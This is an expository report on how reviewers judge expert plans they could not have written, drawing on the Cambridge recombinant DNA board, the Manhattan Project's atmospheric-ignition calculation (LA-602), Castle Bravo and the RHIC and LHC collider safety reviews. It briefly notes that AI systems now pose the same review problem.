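# How institutions vet expert proposals their reviewers could not have produced

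## The problem of judging a plan you could not have written

Governments, regulators and scientific bodies often have to approve or refuse plans they could not have drawn up. A drug company knows its drug better than the agency that licenses it, and a general's staff know their campaign better than the minister who signs the order. In this report, the proposer is the person, team, company or AI system that puts a plan forward and claims that it is safe or will work. The reviewer is whoever has to judge the plan without having been able to produce it. Reviewers have tried to deal with this problem in many ways, including worst-case calculations, war games, rival teams, independent recalculation and proofs that a computer can check.

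James L. Sullivan, the city manager of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced this problem in the summer of 1976. Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for work that included recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Some biologists feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. Others thought the work was safe, and the local news site Cambridge Day recalled fifty years later that there were Nobel laureates on both sides. The city council suspended the research for three months and asked Sullivan to set up a review board.

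Sullivan picked residents for the board, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a physician with a certificate in infectious diseases. By Cambridge Day's account, none of them had done biological research. He told the council in a City of Cambridge letter (1976) that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would become a contest for the neutral votes. He also rejected a board of biologists and geneticists, because the scientists' own disagreement was the reason for the review and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists who had not already taken a view.

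The board had two months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*. It took about four, meeting twice a week and working like a jury. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council voted nine to none for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, which made almost all of the board's conditions law.

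### Reproducing, checking and testing

The Cambridge board did not repeat anybody's experiments. Reproducing a proposal means arriving at it, or at the result that supports it, again through one's own work. Checking it means looking for mistakes in the work the proposer supplied. Testing it means trying the plan, or a smaller or simulated version, and seeing what happens.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a football stand in Chicago in 1942, was both checked and tested. Fermi calculated that the chain reaction would take some minutes to double its power, which would leave time to adjust the controls. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at Chicago, checked that calculation carefully. The team had also run tests by building dozens of smaller piles of graphite and uranium, as the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* recounts.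 Nobody asked for the result to be reproduced, which would have required a second team to work out the design for itself. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, relied on a check instead. He and a committee of scientists that included Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the pile posed little danger, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

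Following a proposer's steps, redoing the work from scratch, and testing the result catch different mistakes. A checker who follows the steps can find a wrong sum but easily inherits a wrong assumption. Someone who starts from scratch has a better chance of noticing the assumption, but this usually takes much more work, though it is disputed whether checking is always easier than producing. A test can expose an error that nobody had thought of, but only if the error appears under the test's conditions.

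### Why a reviewer cannot redo the work

A reviewer may lack the knowledge, the data and equipment, or the time and staff to reproduce a proposal. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), illustrates all three with a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One group of 40 people then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the experiment took some 280 person-years in total. One participant expected a better technique to supersede the measurement within three years.

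One person could not have redone the experiment, even with more money and a longer life. The authors were all experimentalists, and none of them could have made the changes in theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the authors would not even have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

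These shortages have different remedies. A reviewer short of time can extend the deadline, as Cambridge did, or hire more staff. A reviewer short of data can ask for it, and Sullivan's board had the power to request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees. Missing knowledge is harder to remedy, because the reviewer usually has to rely on someone else's. The board could also employ scientific consultants, but then it had to decide which ones to believe.

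### False acceptance and false rejection

False acceptance is approving a proposal with a serious flaw. False rejection is refusing or delaying a sound one. Writers on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apply statisticians' labels for these errors inconsistently. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* uses "Type I" for approving a bad product, while a column in The Daily Signal uses "type II".

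A reviewer who becomes stricter without gaining information makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Better information can reduce both, but much of it comes from the proposer, who decides how much to gather and when to apply. Carpenter and Ting model this as a game between an uninformed regulator with a veto and a better-informed firm that can run public experiments before it submits. When the experimentation period is short, false acceptances are more likely for large firms, whose experiments cost less, and false rejections fall mostly on small firms. When the period is long, the pattern reverses. The error rate in their model therefore depends partly on the proposer, even if the reviewer never changes.

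Compton's reactor came close to being wrongly rejected. Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, for permission to build it under the stadium. He later wrote that Hutchins, a lawyer, could not judge the hazard for himself and, out of concern for the university, could only have said no, which would have been the wrong answer. Compton may have been right, but any confident proposer can reason this way, including one whose calculation is wrong.

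Hutchins would have had good reason to refuse, since institutions usually take more blame for accepting a bad proposal than for rejecting a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can testify, while most of the people whom a delayed drug would have saved never learn of it. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said in 1974 that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings to criticise approvals were too many to count (quoted in Williams, *A killer agency*). Henry Miller recalled an FDA supervisor who agreed that the data on a drug were compelling but still would not sign: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." The story appears in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, on a website critical of the agency. *Deadly Overcaution*,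 from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, raises the neglected question of how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow.

Most of these sources come from campaigners, and a critic's anecdote is weak evidence of how an agency normally behaves. But Schmidt was running the agency, and a journal article, *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015), reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the FDA puts too much weight on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. The agency also faces pressure against delay. As a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008). An agency seems to be blamed for delay only when somebody knows they are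 waiting. A long review in an old case may therefore have been long because the question was hard, or because nobody wanted to sign.

### Whom to believe

Hardwig argues that laypeople should defer to experts. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too, even without being able to follow the expert's evidence. The layperson may raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can judge them. Hardwig allows an exception where the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. This exception is very large for a reviewing institution, because nearly every proposer wants approval.

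In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thought Hardwig was too pessimistic. A novice choosing between two rival experts may have five kinds of evidence, each with a weakness.

Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. When two experts disagree, the novice can still notice that one answers every objection while the other does not, and may infer that the first knows more. But a practised debater can give the same impression. In Cambridge, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, according to Cambridge Day. They also had the existing data on their side, so we cannot tell from this case whether the polish or the data persuaded the board.

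**Agreement among experts.** Numbers count only so far as the experts reached their views separately. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that two experts believe a hypothesis $H$. The weight of their joint testimony is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose each expert believes $H$ 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One expert's belief then multiplies the odds on $H$ by 4, and the beliefs of two independent experts multiply them by 16. If other experts just follow the first, the multiplier stays at 4, however many there are. A second expert who is only partly independent still adds evidence if they would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake. But a novice can rarely tell who copied whom. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle that followers add no evidence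 does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

A novice can infer from a degree or licence that established experts in the field were satisfied with the candidate. Goldman treats this as another form of agreement among experts. It therefore has the same weakness, because experts who are mistaken will certify others based on their mistakes. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials were plentiful but, in Dawes's view, real expertise was doubtful.

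**Interests and biases** are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of cancer drugs, which found that 38% of analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. But often both experts have something to gain, and a bias shared by a whole discipline is very hard for outsiders to detect. Sullivan relied on this kind of evidence when he kept biologists off his board.

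Goldman thinks **track record** may be the best of the five. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A novice can therefore check an expert's past answers without becoming an expert. The difficulty is finding a record that bears on the question at hand. Compton predicted a chain reaction by 1 January 1943, and Fermi's team achieved it on 2 December 1942. Soon afterwards, Compton forecast a first bomb in 1944 and gave a 90% probability that a bomb would succeed. In a memoir passage reprinted in the Isegoria blog post *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the youngest* (2025), Groves called this the most optimistic estimate he received before the first explosion and "not at all justified by the existing knowledge". The bomb did work, but the first explosion came in 1945,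 some thirty months after the Chicago test. Compton's correct prediction about the reactor had been a poor guide to when the bomb would be ready.

### Judging the proposal and judging the proposer

Goldman's list mixes judging the proposal with judging the proposer. A reviewer judges the proposal by working through the premises and checking whether they support the conclusion. If the reviewer looks instead at credentials, interests, past results or conduct in debate, they are judging the proposer, and can only infer that the plan is probably sound because the proposer seems to know the subject. That inference can fail because even an honest and able proposer can make mistakes.

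Real reviews use both, and the Cambridge ordinance also required laboratories to investigate any unusual illness among their workers, report it to the city's health commissioner, and try to monitor whether the host organisms survived in the workers' bodies. A commissioner who could not assess a cloning experiment could still understand a report that a technician was ill. Such conditions let a reviewer approve a plan now and learn more about it later, provided the harm starts small enough for somebody to notice and stop it.

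People now ask the same questions about AI systems, which have begun to produce mathematical proofs, large programs and research plans that their users could not have produced. The reviewer of such a plan may lack both knowledge and time, because the system can draw on more fields than one person knows and writes faster than anyone reads. Writers on AI risk already turn to the older cases. For example, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells how Compton bypassed Hutchins.

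### How much the old cases can teach

Few cases are well documented, and they are not a random sample. We know about the Chicago reactor and the wartime check on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere because the projects became famous. Thousands of routine reviews left files that nobody has studied. False rejections are especially likely to be missing from the record, since a sound plan that reviewers turn down seldom gets the chance to prove itself.

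Even when a well-known case turned out well, it is hard to tell whether the review was good. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research, in the city or anywhere else, in the fifty years since the hearings. That record is equally consistent with a careful review and with a careless review of research that was safe all along. If each plan has a 5% chance of disaster, a board that decides by tossing a coin will still avoid disaster in about 19 of every 20 approvals. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse of the technique and dealt almost entirely with accidents. If he is right, the board missed a class of risk, and the absence of a crisis would never have revealed the omission. A better way to judge a review is to compare the errors the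 reviewers found with those that came to light afterwards, but for many famous cases nobody kept a list of either.

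## Worst-case calculation: could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A reviewer who cannot predict what a plan will do may still be able to work out the worst it could do. A bounding argument makes every uncertain assumption as pessimistic as possible and shows that the feared outcome still does not follow. An engineer who does not know how many people will stand on a footbridge can assume that heavy people will pack it from end to end and check that it holds, so nobody has to agree on the likely crowd. But a bridge that would fail under an impossibly heavy crowd may still be safe in use, so insisting on a bounding argument can lead reviewers to reject safe plans.

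The physicists who built the first atomic bomb used a worst-case calculation to decide whether it could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere.

### The worry and the first answers

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, if they are hot enough to overcome the electrical repulsion between them. In 1941 Fermi suggested to the physicist Edward Teller that a fission explosion might ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. HistoryNet dates the start of the gathering to the second week of July. Teller asked the group what a bomb that could ignite deuterium would do to the air.

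Bethe described the discussion in a 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, who published a transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller suggested that two nitrogen nuclei might collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer went to tell Compton, then his superior. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back.

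This first check was very quick. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory recounted many years later that Bethe came back after an hour and said "rubbish". Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer, talking at a lake in Michigan, agreed that they needed experiments as well as calculations to confirm that a runaway reaction in the air was impossible. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates this meeting to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's story better than the July 1943 date in Nautilus. Physicists at the University of Notre Dame secretly ran some of the experiments on a particle accelerator. The results confirmed Compton's estimate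 of how fast hot matter radiates energy, according to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. But nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until after the war.

Konopinski meanwhile worked through the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. He and Teller apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but we know of that report only from references. The Trinity test of the bomb took place on 16 July 1945. The report that people now cite, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Some popular accounts wrongly place it six months before. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but we cannot tell whether the numbers or caveats were the same.

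### How LA-602 works

Fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air, and radiation would remove it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out to show that radiation wins at every temperature, so that a reaction would die out wherever it started. They called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{energy lost to radiation per second}}{\text{energy gained from fusion per second}}$$

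A reaction can sustain itself only if $S$ falls to 1 or below at some temperature $T$.

**The gain.** The authors concentrated on nitrogen because air is mostly nitrogen and because oxygen nuclei are more stable and would yield little energy. They also considered hydrogen, since a bomb over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam, and concluded that it posed less of a threat. The energy that fusion supplies each second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

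$$\frac{1}{2}\, N \,\langle \sigma v \rangle\, Q$$

Here $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, $v$ is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and $Q$ is the energy that one reaction releases. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The cross-section, $\sigma$, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns, and one barn is $10^{-24}$ square centimetres. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature.

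The authors knew $N$ and could calculate the speeds, but they had no measurement of $\sigma$. Their stated policy in such cases was "exaggerating the dangers", so they set the cross-section at about 2 barns, roughly the physical size of the nuclei, which amounts to assuming that nuclei fuse every time they touch. In one version of the calculation they kept this value even at low speeds, where repulsion keeps most nuclei apart. In another they reduced it at low speeds, using a standard formula for the chance of getting past the repulsion.

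They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Many real reactions would yield less. With these values, each nitrogen nucleus would gain roughly 1.3 million MeV per second at a temperature of 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

The products of fusion share their energy first with other nuclei, which pass some of it on to electrons. The electrons lose energy by emitting X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. To find how hot the electrons would get, the authors looked for the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

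They had a second argument in case the air was not transparent. If the hot region was large enough to trap its own radiation, the reactions would have to fill the whole region with radiation at the same enormous temperature, and they would supply far too little energy to do so. The precaution was sensible, since the Trinity fireball was opaque at its peak and held its heat in, as Wiescher and Langanke note.

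At lower temperatures, the calculated losses were thousands of times larger than the gains, but this safety factor fell quickly as the temperature rose. The abstract, as quoted by Wiescher, calls this a "disquieting feature" and gives a factor of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV.

That margin is thin for a calculation of whether a bomb could destroy the world. The gain is proportional to the cross-section, so a true value of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have brought the factor down to 1. Cross-sections can also be much larger than the nucleus itself, and some nuclei capture slow neutrons with cross-sections of thousands of barns. Two nitrogen nuclei are different because they repel each other, and Wiescher considers the 2-barn figure crude but most likely a reliable upper limit. A reviewer would have needed to know a fair amount of nuclear physics to see why nitrogen is different.

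"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also examines whether a bomb could heat a large enough volume of air. An alpha particle from the reaction would travel about 57 metres before giving up its energy, so a smaller hot region would lose energy as fast particles escaped. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The paper estimates that at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb fell short of the resulting requirement by about eight orders of magnitude.

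They also checked the reaction that produces oxygen and carbon, which Bethe remembered from 1942. Its heavier products stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of about 7 metres might be enough. But this reaction releases less energy, so the safety factor is larger.

The abstract, reproduced in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, also covers far bigger bombs, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a cube ten metres on a side. In a very large mass of hot air, light would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy, a process called Compton scattering. The physicists calculated that this extra loss would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres. They deliberately left out several other effects that would probably have cooled the air, because their policy was not to count on uncertain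 effects.

According to the abstract, Compton scattering makes a chain reaction in air "impossible". The authors were more cautious on the last page, where they wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that a "distant possibility" remained of some less simple mode of burning. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic damage worldwide through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable". An official who read only the abstract would have been more confident than the authors were.

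### The "three in a million" story

Many retellings give a probability that the bomb would destroy the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. In Nautilus's version, Compton would continue the project only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is a limit on acceptable risk and the second is an estimate of the risk, and they differ by a factor of nine.

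Neither deserves much trust. Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his own calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss and contains no probability. To derive a figure like one in three million from it, somebody would have had to estimate how likely each assumption was to be wrong.

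Bethe denied that there had been any real doubt. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He told Horgan that at Trinity he worried only that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. Before the test, Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe described this as a joke to relieve the tension.

Bethe was right about the physics, but I would not take his certainty as a description of what everyone thought in 1945.

 

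Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. Still, Wiescher and Langanke also think that without measured cross-sections nobody could have called ignition impossible before the test. When Bethe called it "impossible", he also assumed that the reasoning contained no mistake, and the chance of a mistake is a separate question.

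### Who reviewed the calculation

Everyone known to have checked the calculation before Trinity worked for the project building the bomb. Teller raised the concern, Bethe answered it, and Konopinski did the detailed work with Teller. Teller's involvement helped because he knew the case for danger and had no reason to dismiss it lightly, but by 1946 he was also the leading advocate of a much larger bomb.

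Compton came closest to being an independent reviewer. He had not made the calculation, he had authority over Oppenheimer in 1942, and he was a leading expert on the radiation half of the problem. If Bethe is right that Compton never saw the calculations, Compton must have relied on what Oppenheimer and others told him. His position would then have been much like the one Hutchins would have faced over the reactor, except that Compton could have followed the argument if someone had shown it to him.

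It is unclear whether anyone told the civilian authorities about this risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US defence analyst, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there was no historical evidence that the scientists had. At least one civilian official had heard of the worry, though this hardly amounted to a review. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior government science administrator, watched Trinity from the base camp. The flash was longer and brighter than he expected, and he wrote that his "instantaneous reaction was that something had gone wrong" and that the atmosphere had caught fire. He recalled that people had once discussed this as a possibility and had joked about it a few minutes earlier.

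In Germany the question did reach the head of government, but without a calculation to answer it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no clear answer. According to Speer's memoir, which Nautilus quotes, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Nautilus says Germany failed to pursue the bomb seriously because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

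### Bridgman's objection and the later checks

In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a physicist about to win a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the US Navy's planned tests in the Pacific. One bomb was to explode underwater, and Bridgman worried that it might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but objected that even the best human mind has "not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" far into new territory. He wrote that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

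This objection applies to any bounding argument, because the people making one can exaggerate only the dangers they have thought of. LA-602 concedes the same point when it mentions a "less simple mode of burning". Taken alone, though, Bridgman's objection would count against almost any new experiment, and he gave no way to tell which ones to stop. He was more worried about the public's reaction than about the danger to the planet. He feared that people might turn against science altogether if they later learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

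Bridgman's letter reached General Groves, but there is no clear sign that it changed the tests. Bethe published an article that month on whether air or water could explode. William Blandy, the admiral in charge, assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. The underwater explosion went ahead on 25 July, about three weeks before the date on LA-602, so the fullest written argument came too late for that test as well.

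The experiments that LA-602 called for took longer. A new cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, began operating at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1952. Alexander Zucker, the young physicist who ran the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the government wanted them. Wiescher and Langanke report that the results showed nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Later data suggest that the cross-section probably never exceeds 1 barn. If so, the safety factor of 1.6 should have been at least 3.2.

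The public argument returned in 1975, when H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, retold Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. Bethe replied that the claim was nonsense. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published a new analysis in *Physical Review A*, which seems to have given Dudley what he asked for.

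Weaver and Wood calculated what conditions a nuclear detonation would need to spread, and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation under any circumstances. For the oceans to burn, seawater would have to contain twenty times as much deuterium as it does, and even then the trigger would have to release 20 million megatons. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961. A gap that large makes the result easier for an outsider to judge than that of LA-602, whose safety factor of 1.6 means little to someone who does not know how far to trust the cross-section.

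Weaver and Wood worked at a weapons laboratory, and Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so their analysis was not fully independent. But they published it where any physicist could challenge it, although this was thirty-four years after the Trinity test, too late to inform the decision to go ahead.

More recent work supports the conclusion. Wiescher and Langanke note that real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, far too cool for nitrogen nuclei to fuse at a significant rate. They also identify a reaction that the 1946 analysis left out, in which neutrons from the bombs turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the air. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, but it shows that the 1946 analysis, though careful, did not list everything a bomb could do to nitrogen.

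### Castle Bravo

An omission at the same laboratory did much more damage eight years after LA-602. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use the test as an example of a sound theory applied through a faulty model.

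The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, producing more tritium and much more energy. The physicists had left this reaction out, even though they understood nuclear reactions in general and knew that the stakes were high.

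The prediction for Castle Bravo was a best estimate, so its failure does not show that bounding arguments fail. A proper worst case would have counted all the lithium as fuel, but the designers thought they knew how lithium-7 behaved and so would not have made that assumption. The actual yield was roughly two to four times the prediction. An error of that size in the energy gain would have wiped out LA-602's margin of 1.6. The argument about heating was the stronger protection because the same error would not have closed the enormous gap between the energy of any real bomb and the energy needed to heat the air that far.

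## Particle collider reviews and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

A worst-case calculation covers only the dangers its authors have thought of. Particle physicists have an argument that seems to avoid this limit. If the conditions of an experiment have already occurred many times in nature without a disaster, nobody needs a complete list of what could go wrong with it.

Physicists have used this argument to defend two colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, started up in 2008 and mostly collides protons. Critics feared that either collider might produce something that would destroy the Earth.

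### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to examine the most extreme fear about colliders, which is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees estimated that about $10^{47}$ collisions like RHIC's had already happened in the region from which vacuum decay could have reached the Earth. RHIC would add about $2 \times 10^{11}$ in ten years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that dividing the second number by the first gives a limit of $2 \times 10^{-36}$ on the chance that RHIC would set off vacuum decay.

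Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC would produce about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

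But a collider can produce much slower debris than a cosmic ray does. When two cars of equal weight and speed crash head-on, the wreckage stays roughly where they met, whereas a car that hits a parked one pushes it down the road. A collider's beams meet head-on, so whatever they create may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, and the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A dangerous object moving that fast might break up in its next collision or pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from a collider could stay and grow. This difference matters a great deal for strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay, which would start wherever the collision happened.

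### The Brookhaven review of 1999

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether RHIC might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it would not, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of strangelets. The law professor Eric Johnson tells the story in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and form something like an atom. A stable, negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, perhaps growing until it had turned the whole Earth into a dense ball about a hundred metres in radius.

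Before the end of July, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists for a safety report: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. Their report is dated 28 September 1999.

The panel argued that a disaster required four unlikely things. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) had to last long enough to do harm, they had to be negatively charged, and RHIC had to be able to make them. The last seemed especially doubtful, because strangelets would be cold and dense while RHIC's collisions are extremely hot. Jaffe and colleagues used one model of how particles clump together to estimate that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in $10^{46}$ collisions.

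They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon's bare surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. How much this proves depends on how closely the lunar collisions have to resemble RHIC's. In the revised version of the review, the Moon's survival limits the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime to 2 in 100 billion if collisions between iron nuclei at fairly low energies count, and to 1 in 100,000 if only iron collisions at RHIC's energies count. The closest match is gold hitting iron at RHIC's energies, and for those collisions the Moon's survival sets no useful limit.

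All these figures assume that some lunar strangelets would have been slow enough to survive. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) covers the case in which none were. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, and the products can then be as slow as RHIC's. Slow strangelets would drift until a new star swept them up, and would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this the three physicists derived a limit on the risk of about 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

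This argument has a gap too. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start growing at RHIC, but decay long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged the gap in their revised version and thanked Kent, a critic of the review, and Walter Wagner, the reader who had written to *Scientific American*, for correspondence about it. They conceded that with sufficiently pessimistic assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, but they considered those assumptions contrived and said their case rested on the theory anyway. A physicist might reasonably accept this. But outsiders still had to trust the theory to judge RHIC, which the Moon argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

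### Kent's criticism and the revised odds

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to the conclusions both groups drew from their numbers. The first version of the Brookhaven report limited the chance of destroying the Earth to about 1 in 10,000 under one set of assumptions and 1 in 50,000 under another, and said that these limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

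In a note added in 2015, he guessed how the panel had come to write this. Let $p$ be the chance that RHIC causes a disaster. On the panel's assumptions, cosmic rays would then have made about $10{,}000\,p$ dangerous strangelets on the Moon. If that is the expected number, the chance that there were none, and that the Moon survived, is

$$e^{-10{,}000\,p}$$

If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have had only about an $e^{-10{,}000}$ chance of surviving, so its survival rules out near-certain disaster. But if the risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of disasters on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would survive with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Its survival is therefore very little evidence against a risk that small. Kent suspects that the panel ruled out a high chance of disaster but overlooked the small chances that also needed ruling out.

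Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they called it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the annual risk were at their own limit of 2 in a billion, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%.

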